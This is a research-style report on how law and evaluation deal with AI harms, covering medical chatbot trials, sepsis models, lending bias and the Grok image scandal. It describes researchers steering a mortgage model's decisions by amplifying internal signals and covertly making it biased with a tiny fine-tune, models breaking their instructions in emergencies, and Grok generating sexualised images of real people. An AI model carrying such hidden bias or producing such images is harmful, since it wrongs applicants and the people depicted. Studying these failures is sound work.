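| | SCHUFA | Dun & Bradstreet Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | Complaint in October 2018 | Austrian court finds a breach in October 2019 |
| Question sent to the EU court | October 2021 | February 2022 |
| EU judgment | December 2023 | February 2025 |
| Left for the national court | Whether German scoring law permits the practice | What exactly the company must tell CK |

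The Austrian case was also on hold for more than a year while the judges dealt with SCHUFA. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the SCHUFA judgment was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. A lender could have replaced its scoring model several times in that period.

Very few disputes reach court. Suppose automated scoring wrongly turns down 10,000 people a year. If one in 100 suspects the score, one in ten of those complains, and one in 20 of those who complain goes to court, there will be one lawsuit every two years. The people who sue are also unusual. OQ and CK both knew that they had been refused and could find out who had supplied the score. A patient whom the triage assistant put too far down the queue would probably think that the hospital was busy. The decided cases therefore overrepresent harms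 that people can see, and are weak evidence of how common any kind of failure is.

The lack of a case is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that nobody was hurt, nobody noticed, the company settled quietly or no authority had a mandate to act. A regulator's rejection is not conclusive either. The authority in Hesse turned OQ down in 2020, but three years later the Court read Article 22 in her favour.

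The judges could reach that result because the legislators had left "decision" undefined. Much of the AI Act gives judges less room. They can interpret the entries on its closed list of high-risk uses but cannot add new ones. A court could not make tenancy advice a high-risk use, for example, even if many tenants lost their homes after a charity's chatbot gave them the wrong deadline.

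## Experiments that test a model alone and then in use

Courts hear about a harm only after somebody has noticed it, but researchers can look for one beforehand by testing a model alone and then testing people who use it on the same cases. If the model passes and the people fail, a regulator who checked only the model would have approved something that doesn't work in practice. No regulator took part in the experiments below, so they can show what a check on the model would miss, but not how a real regulator would have responded.

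### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the most useful experiment of this kind. They released the paper in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 under another title. They worked with a group of doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain.

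According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), the team first gave the scenarios to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. The team then asked 1,298 people in Britain to investigate the symptoms and decide what to do. Some were randomly assigned one of the models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

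Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that these models did not help these people with these scenarios. The reason is less clear. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes misled them. In a scenario with symptoms of a brain bleed, one participant who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while another who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much of the drop came from the participants' errors and how much from the models'.

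The score for identifying the condition fell by 60 points once people were involved, which is close to a pure combination failure. The score for choosing the right action fell by only 12 points, but the models were already wrong 44% of the time when tested alone. A regulator who tested for the right action would have had good reason to stop the models at that stage, so the result of testing a model alone depends heavily on which score the regulator asks for.

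The AI Act does not require evaluations of advanced models to involve patients, and medical device law usually does not cover general chatbots, so no one was required to run the experiment that found this problem. The participants were acting out a script, so the gap between the model's performance alone and in use could be smaller or larger for real patients. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than someone who has read a description, but may be too frightened or ill to explain it well.

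### A health chatbot and the format of its exam

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, including how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested the product without any users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (52%), the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

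All 64 answers concerned two illnesses, a serious asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In a supplementary test on strokes and three other textbook emergencies, the product made no such mistake in 128 answers. The 52% figure therefore applies to emergencies that develop gradually and is a weak estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

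The result may also depend on how the researchers asked, since they made the product answer with a letter from A to D and banned it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the emergencies, the models' answers were not urgent enough in 17% of cases in the original exam format and 50% in free text. All the free-text misses advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the four-point scale counted as too slow. The format had the opposite effect in an earlier test on a single asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

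Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system will set its own measures and pass marks before testing, so it could honestly report a 17% miss rate for a product that would miss 50% in another format. An assessor who saw only one figure could not tell that the format had affected the result.

The clearest fault Ramaswamy and colleagues found does not depend on the scale. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the product showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms. When the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger, the banner never appeared. Testing the banner on a single symptom-only version would have missed this fault.

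Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. They may be right, but an experiment cannot settle the question, because a triage tool would still be a medical device even if it never made a mistake.

### Telling a model to stay outside device law

A company might try to keep its chatbot outside device law by instructing it not to behave like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that it was supporting doctors in an outpatient office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. They also told it to offer only information that supports a health professional's decisions, and not to replace or direct the professional's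 judgement, especially in an emergency.

The researchers then made three requests in each of five medical fields, five times over. They asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally for help as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. In a second round they added 48 examples of device and non-device advice, copied from the FDA's own guidance. The table gives the share of answers that included device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment:

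| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instructions worked when little was at stake but failed in emergencies, where the examples did not help either. Each figure is based on only 25 answers to five scenarios, so Llama-3's 52% could easily be 35% or 70% in a larger test. The direction of the results is clear enough, at least for models from 2024.

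An earlier version of the paper from 2024 called these answers "noncompliant" with FDA guidance. The published version calls them "device-like", which is more accurate because the guidance is not binding. Some of them might no longer count as device-like under the looser guidance the FDA issued in January 2026, though that is less likely for the emergencies.

Weissman and colleagues considered all the advice clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to accept for Llama-3's suggestion of aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat, or for a stroke, which it could worsen if the cause is a bleed. But much of the advice was good, and a model that obeyed the rules would have withheld it. A bystander at an opioid overdose is better off hearing about naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, than getting a cautious answer that keeps the model outside medical device law.

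Instructions can also change when a model gives advice. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question in 9 of 12 tests. When instructed on how to begin a consultation, the models did this in none of 12 tests, but they still did not reliably draw out the decisive facts. The study used only four cases and three models, so it is weak evidence that instructions control the order of a conversation better than its substance.

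### Doctors with a model beside them

The American exclusion for decision-support software rests on the idea that a professional can check a recommendation before acting on it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tests a similar idea. Forty-six doctors who assess skin conditions saw a model's answers and the sources it cited. Some answers or citations were wrong, and the invitation did not warn the doctors about this. Across 736 pairs of decisions, the doctors became more accurate, but they also relied on wrong answers even though they could see the cited sources.

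Trained users gain a lot from models in some trials and almost nothing in others. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and describes another trial, of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points. Among 68 medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one.

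So the Oxford result doesn't apply to everyone who uses a model. But in these trials somebody had already gathered the facts and written up the case, work that Bean's participants often did badly. A hospital that gave patients a model because it had helped doctors would be relying on trials that didn't test how patients use it.

### Mortgage recommendations and a bias below the surface

The most recent lending test, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), looks reassuring at first because the models approved applicants with typically Black and typically white American names at the same rate and with the same confidence. It used 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. It mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 and repeated the core tests on a Llama and a Qwen model. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England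 but wrote in a personal capacity.

They then looked at the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it reads an application. The difference between the paired applications grew from layer to layer but did not affect the answer. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back at a middle layer, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in one direction but few in the other. Which direction worked depended on the model. They also made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 additional parameters, about one for every two million already in Gemma 3.

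Their result shows a weakness in how the rules on models and the rules on products fit together. An auditor could test the original model, find no bias and approve it, and a vendor could then tune it for a bank. Such a small change would not make the vendor the provider of a modified model. Once the EU's high-risk duties take effect, they will still cover the finished credit-scoring system. But the American bank guidance that would prompt a new validation does not cover generative AI.

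The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Nobody manually amplifies a hidden signal in a working bank, and Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately trained the model to be biased. However, earlier research they cite found that tuning a model for another purpose can accidentally remove its safeguards.

In the experiment that started this line of work, reported in a 2024 working paper, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage data. Leading models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the difference in approvals disappeared and the difference in interest rates shrank.

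The difference in results is more likely due to the experiments' design than to newer models having fixed the problem, since the Llama and Qwen versions that Tripathy and Buckmann tested also date from 2024. Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race outright, while Tripathy and Buckmann let the name suggest it. Using names is closer to practice, since every application has one and a careful lender would keep race out of the prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann also asked only for approval or refusal, so they did not test interest rates, where the earlier bias had been harder to remove. Nobody appears to have rerun these experiments on the strongest models of late 2026.

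Both experiments tested a model alone, without a loan officer. No study like the Oxford one has tested whether loan officers correct a biased recommendation or pass it on.

### Whether better models will close the difference

Bean's result may not apply to today's leading models, which are far stronger than GPT-4o and Llama 3. A stronger model might make up for a patient's vague description, but how much that would help depends on where the errors occur.

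Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time once it has the decisive fact, 70% of patients mention that fact, and 80% of those who get the right advice follow it. If every other case goes wrong, 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 53%, of patients follow the right advice. Improving the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% raises that to 55%. Asking better questions, so that 95% of patients mention the fact, raises it to 72%.

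Google researchers have tested the questioning on people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker built on the Gemini model. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four collected more information before producing a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were on average about 28% more accurate. A company can therefore remove part of the difficulty by redesigning the product around the model, which supports the objection in a modified form.

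But Breda and colleagues scored the list that the system produced, while Bean scored what people concluded and chose to do. People can still make a poor decision when given a good list. The Google figures also come from only the 1,228 participants (about 9%) who reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

Even without users, a stronger model does not always apply what it knows. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on medical advice that had changed. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised a revision 20.1 percentage points more often than it fully incorporated it into its answer. More capable models gave better recommendations, but this gap did not shrink in proportion.

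Developers would like a cheaper test than a trial with thousands of people. One option is a simulated patient, a second program that answers the model's questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians solved 48% of 60 hard cases with such a patient, and a set of mostly older models averaged 27%. *MedRoundsQA* argues for using simulations before human studies. That is a sensible way to reject bad products early but a less safe way to approve good ones, because Bean's team concluded that simulated conversations had failed to predict the problems real people had, according to Nature Asia (2026).

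Asking users whether they liked the product is cheaper still. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study Google offered to 5,960 American adults, people who used a structured assistant were more likely to feel prepared for their appointment than those who used a plain chatbot. Feeling prepared may be worth something in itself, but lay people are poor judges of medical quality. When five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the physicians' scores differed clearly between the products, while the lay people's scores hardly differed.

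A hospital is in some ways better placed than Google to run the missing experiment. In ten weeks, a hospital that sees 200 emergency patients a day would have as many participants as the Fitbit study, and it would know what was wrong with most of them and where they went next.

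## Studies and surveys of AI systems in use

Researchers at the University of Michigan used hospital records to check a tool for detecting sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The tool, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, missed two-thirds of cases.

### The sepsis alarm in hospital record software

Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, released the tool in 2018. It calculated a risk score for each patient from data already in the record and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019:

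- Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays. The tool flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709.
- It flagged 6,971 stays in all, or 18%, so only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.
- Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and an alarm helps those patients most.

The researchers also calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the tool before relying on it. One hospital is also a small basis for judging a national product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations of this version.

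Part of the difference came from how Epic had built the model. It counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases where a doctor already suspected an infection.

Epic sold this version without FDA clearance. The FDA did not publish final guidance on the exclusion for decision-support software until September 2022, when it gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. Federal certification of record software did not test whether its predictions were accurate. For the tool's first four years, it was therefore unclear whether the law treated it as a device, and no one checked its accuracy except hospitals that chose to. Since the 2022 guidance, leaving such products on sale without review looks more like a failure of enforcement than a gap in the scope of the rules.

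Since January 2025, the federal disclosure rule for predictive tools has also applied to Epic. If it had applied in 2019, a hospital could have seen Epic's figures, but those figures were optimistic. The rule does not require a hospital that gets a worse result to report it to Epic or other customers.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Hospitals can now tune the model on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it this way. They set each system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

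| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms per 100 patients without sepsis | 17 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because there was no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught, counting those left out | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

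The last row is calculated from the other figures. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Many of them were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to notice without an alarm, but a hospital that expected the tool to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would find that it caught fewer.

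The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. However, a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss many more cases than Emory. Its flags were also right half as often, even though sepsis was slightly more common there, so the difference can't come from how common the disease is, unlike in the earlier example of the specialist clinic and the general practice. The model raised more false alarms among Michigan's patients, who were often more complex cases.

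Staff would still see a lot of alerts. They would have to evaluate 21 to 35 of them to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, which reduces the number but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only where doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised doesn't appear as a miss, just as a wrongly refused borrower doesn't appear in a bank's default figures. The study also did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

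According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The old version's poor results had been public for four years by then. A regulator that had cleared the tool could have pressed Epic to withdraw that version.

### An algorithm that used past costs to measure need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. Many choose the patients with software that predicts who will need the most care. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The data included the algorithm's scores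 and what happened to the patients afterwards.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost over the next year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

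The bills in the data were accurate, and so were the model's predictions of cost, so an auditor who checked only the data or only the model would have missed the problem. The fault was in using cost to decide who needed care, and it became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. This is among the best documented combination failures in AI. The tool's makers could also have found it, since they chose what the tool predicted and knew how customers would use it.

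After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Together they changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

No regulator had to approve the algorithm. American privacy law permitted the use of the records, and the tool was outside the FDA's usual work because it allocated places in a programme rather than diagnosing anyone. Discrimination law did apply, but no regulator was checking compliance until outside researchers supplied the evidence. Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company's owner, UnitedHealth, warning that such results were unlawful.

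The rules have changed a little since then. The federal civil rights rule on hospitals' decision tools would cover this algorithm because it used patients' age and sex, but a hospital could test it for bias by age and sex without considering race. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Providers of these systems will have to check for bias, but a private hospital's programme may not be covered.

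### The FDA's list of AI devices

Devices that the FDA has authorised are better documented. The agency publishes a list of them, which had about 1,250 entries by July 2025, and researchers can read the public summary of each decision.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries for 903 devices. Of these, 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study, and 218 stated that there had been none. Only 12 of the studies were randomised trials. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that 3.6% of 692 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and fewer than one in five gave their age.

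These figures cover only public information, and a maker may have given the FDA more than its summary contains, so the studies don't prove that 96% of makers ignored race. But a hospital that wants to know whether a skin-lesion tool was tested on patients like its own has only the summary and what the salesperson provides. This shows that information can fail to reach the people who need it even under a single, well-established set of rules.

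*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls, all involving 60 of the 950 devices studied. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made a little over half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

This does not show that large companies make worse products, because a faulty device can have a clean record if it is rarely used. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which shows up once in 100,000 scans. A device that reads a million scans a year will show it ten times a year, and one that reads 5,000 will show it once in 20 years.

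*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that missing information about clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with recall. This correlation is consistent with the idea that testing before sale prevents later problems, but makers that publish little may also differ in other ways. Few of the devices were formally withdrawn from the market.

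### Faults that incident reports miss

The FDA also keeps a public database of medical device problems reported by makers, hospitals and others. These reports are a poor guide to AI faults because the people who write them often can't tell what went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) covers 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. The problem might have involved the AI in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell.

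*More than Algorithms* (2023), an earlier analysis by Lyell, Wang and colleagues, covered 266 reports. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. Checking only the model would miss most of these problems, though device regulators look at more than the model.

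Faults that somebody notices immediately are also more likely to be reported. If a mammography tool freezes, the radiographer complains that morning, but if it misses a tumour, the patient may learn of it two years later, and nobody may connect it with the software. The share of reports about misuse or wrong answers is therefore probably too low, but the database can't show by how much.

The FDA's list includes neither the sepsis alarm nor the cost algorithm, so these counts leave out the best known failures of AI in American hospitals. A register can show how well a regime handles the products it covers, but finding the products it leaves out requires other methods, most commonly asking the people who use them.

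### What hospitals say about testing

The American Hospital Association sends hospitals a survey about their information technology each year. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers for the federal health department. In 2024, 2,253 general hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%, and 71% of those that answered the question used predictive AI connected to their records. The 1,587 that used it were asked whether they checked it:

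| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | For accuracy | For bias | After going live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Checked some or few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Did not know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

Almost no hospitals said that they checked nothing. One in five could not say whether anyone had looked for bias, which is more telling because each hospital had passed the questionnaire to whoever knew most about its software.

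The figures had improved since 2023, when 63% of hospitals checked all or most models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Published figures from this survey vary a lot depending on how they count hospitals that check only some models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% tested accuracy on their own data in 2023, while Chang and colleagues put the share that checked any models at 80%. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their tools in 2024, which matches the share that monitored all or most of them.

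The federal analysts weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that replied and those that did not, but they could not adjust for how careful each hospital was. If 57% of those that replied checked most models for bias but only 30% of the others did, the national figure would be about 44%. A hospital may also count reading the vendor's test results as an evaluation. Michigan's experience suggests that reading those results is a poor substitute for testing the tool on the hospital's own patients.

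Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating the tools, and a quarter named four. This could be the useful duplication Landau describes, or it could be Buzbee's case of a shared problem that nobody takes on. The survey doesn't show which, because it covered who was accountable but not who had stopped a bad tool.

The next wave of the survey, from April to October 2025, had answers from 2,351 hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used these answers in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* to study which tools hospitals had and where the tools came from, so the 2024 figures on testing still appear to be the newest. Those figures are already dated, because the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, mostly for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the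 notes. Almost a third had a chatbot for patients.

Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had bought at least some of it from companies other than their record supplier. The federal disclosure rule does little for this part of the market. The 2024 survey questions about accuracy and bias were also about predictive tools, so these surveys don't show how many hospitals test whether an AI note-taker leaves out a patient's allergy.

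### What British financial firms know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat their customers, have asked more directly whether firms understand the AI they use. They published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. It covered 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others, of which 105 answered the full set of questions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

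*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important to their business, up from 35% in 2024. Of the firms asked, 77% reported deep knowledge of AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% reported it for systems from other companies, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

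A bank that doesn't know how a system works can still test its results, as in the example of the document reader and the disability benefits. But 54% of firms said they had trouble applying model-risk principles to vendors' models, the most common governance difficulty they reported. British banks have instructions for checking such models, but the survey suggests these don't help much when the vendor won't disclose how the product works.

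DIGIT also reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews. Writing a policy is much easier than monitoring a system every month, so a regulator that asked only for policies would overestimate how well firms oversee their AI.

The trend since 2024 is harder to determine. In that year's survey of 118 firms, 34% claimed complete understanding of their AI and 46% only partial understanding (Bank of England, 2024). The 2026 question was worded differently and covered bought and in-house systems separately. The two sets of firms also differ, as the supervisors warned. An apparent drop from 34% to 24% would be an artefact of comparing two different questions.

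Britain has begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, and supervision was due to start in July 2026. According to Wraight, it is limited to resilience. Under this power, supervisors can therefore ask whether a cloud service would survive a cyberattack, but not why a credit model running on it misreads benefit payments.

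### The missing comparison

None of this research compares divided with integrated oversight. British banks have rules on model risk and American hospitals have no equivalent, but comparing the two surveys doesn't show whether the banking rules work. About half of the British financial firms monitored their AI continuously, while 58% of the hospitals monitored all or most of their predictive tools. These figures aren't directly comparable because the hospitals answered about one kind of AI and the financial firms answered about every kind. Many of the firms were also insurers or investment companies, to which the bank rules don't apply.

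A fair test would compare similar products under two regulatory arrangements and count harm the same way in both. The EU may unintentionally create one. From August 2028, lifts with AI safety components will be subject to both the AI Act and the law on lifts, while machinery will mostly be subject only to its own law. Researchers could compare accidents in the two groups, although lifts and machines differ in other ways, and they would need many accidents to detect a difference. If each group had 100,000 AI-equipped products and one in 10,000 injured somebody each year, there would be about ten injuries a year in each group, and even a one-third reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance.

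## Harms that crossed several regimes: Grok images and companion chatbots

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. They replied to a stranger's picture with a one-line request, and Grok publicly posted the altered version underneath. xAI, the AI company that makes Grok, had bought X nine months earlier, so one group controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform. Several sets of rules each covered part of what happened, which makes the case a good test of whether the divisions between them caused the harm.

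### How many images, and who reacted first

LexisNexis (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days. The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. It estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualised images appeared to show children, but this rests on 101 images in the sample, so the true figure could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the three million did not show nudity.

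On 9 January 2026 X limited the public image tool to paying users. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok the next day, before the main British and EU regulators had opened a case. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, although Reuters reporters were still getting such images from the chatbot at the end of the month.

These rules applied, or nearly applied, at the time:

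| Rules | What they reached in January 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms | X's duty to assess and reduce the risks of its service | European Commission investigation since 26 January |
| GDPR | Any use of photos of identifiable people, on X or in the chatbot | Irish data protection inquiry since February |
| EU AI Act | Duties on the model behind Grok, which the Commission could not enforce until August | New prohibition from 2 December |
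| UK Online Safety Act | Images that users shared on X | Ofcom investigation since 12 January |
| UK data protection law | Both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok | Investigation by the privacy regulator since 3 February |
| UK criminal law | Sharing such images, but not yet making them | Making or requesting them became a crime on 6 February |

### The missing chapter in X's risk reports

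The DSA's strictest duties apply to very large platforms such as X, which must look for "systemic risks" in their services and reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the issues under investigation, including whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Commission also extended its ongoing investigation into X's recommender systems, which it had opened in December 2023.

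Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reviewed the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the DSA. None mentions Grok as a risk, and in one X rates the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system that X had to assess. The Commission has not yet said whether it agrees, and X might answer that xAI's chatbot is a separate product. If Vergnolle is right, X's annual reports to the Commission lacked an assessment that the law already required.

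Ireland is involved because X runs its European business from Dublin. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is supporting the Commission's investigation, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Its own case against X, announced in September in *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026), is about age checks, not the images. The Data Protection Commission, which already had an inquiry open into the training of Grok, opened another in February into the images. By early December, neither the European Commission nor the two Irish regulators had published a decision on the images.

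### Whether the British rules covered a chatbot on its own

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and concluded three weeks later that it could not investigate xAI too. Ofcom explained that the main part of the Online Safety Act covers AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or find it through a search. That part of the Act does not cover one-to-one conversations with a chatbot that offers neither function, though separate rules on age checks apply if the chatbot produces pornography.

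Suppose two men each ask Grok to undress the same colleague in a photo. One asks in a reply on X, and the other uses Grok's own app and keeps the picture on his phone. The model and the image are the same, but the duties Ofcom is investigating apply only to the first request. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the Technology Secretary had already accepted that the Online Safety Act did not cover all chatbots.

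The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, could cover part of this gap. It opened its own investigation into both companies on the day Ofcom explained its limits. Figueiredo (2026) describes the two investigations as "parallel but differently scoped". The ICO can ask whether xAI had a legal basis for using people's photographs and whether it built in safeguards. These questions apply to the app as well as to X.

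In June 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create intimate images of adults without consent, but the government had not brought the offence into force when the images began to spread. It did so on 6 February, four weeks after X's first restrictions. Ministers could have brought it into force with a short order at any time in the previous half-year.

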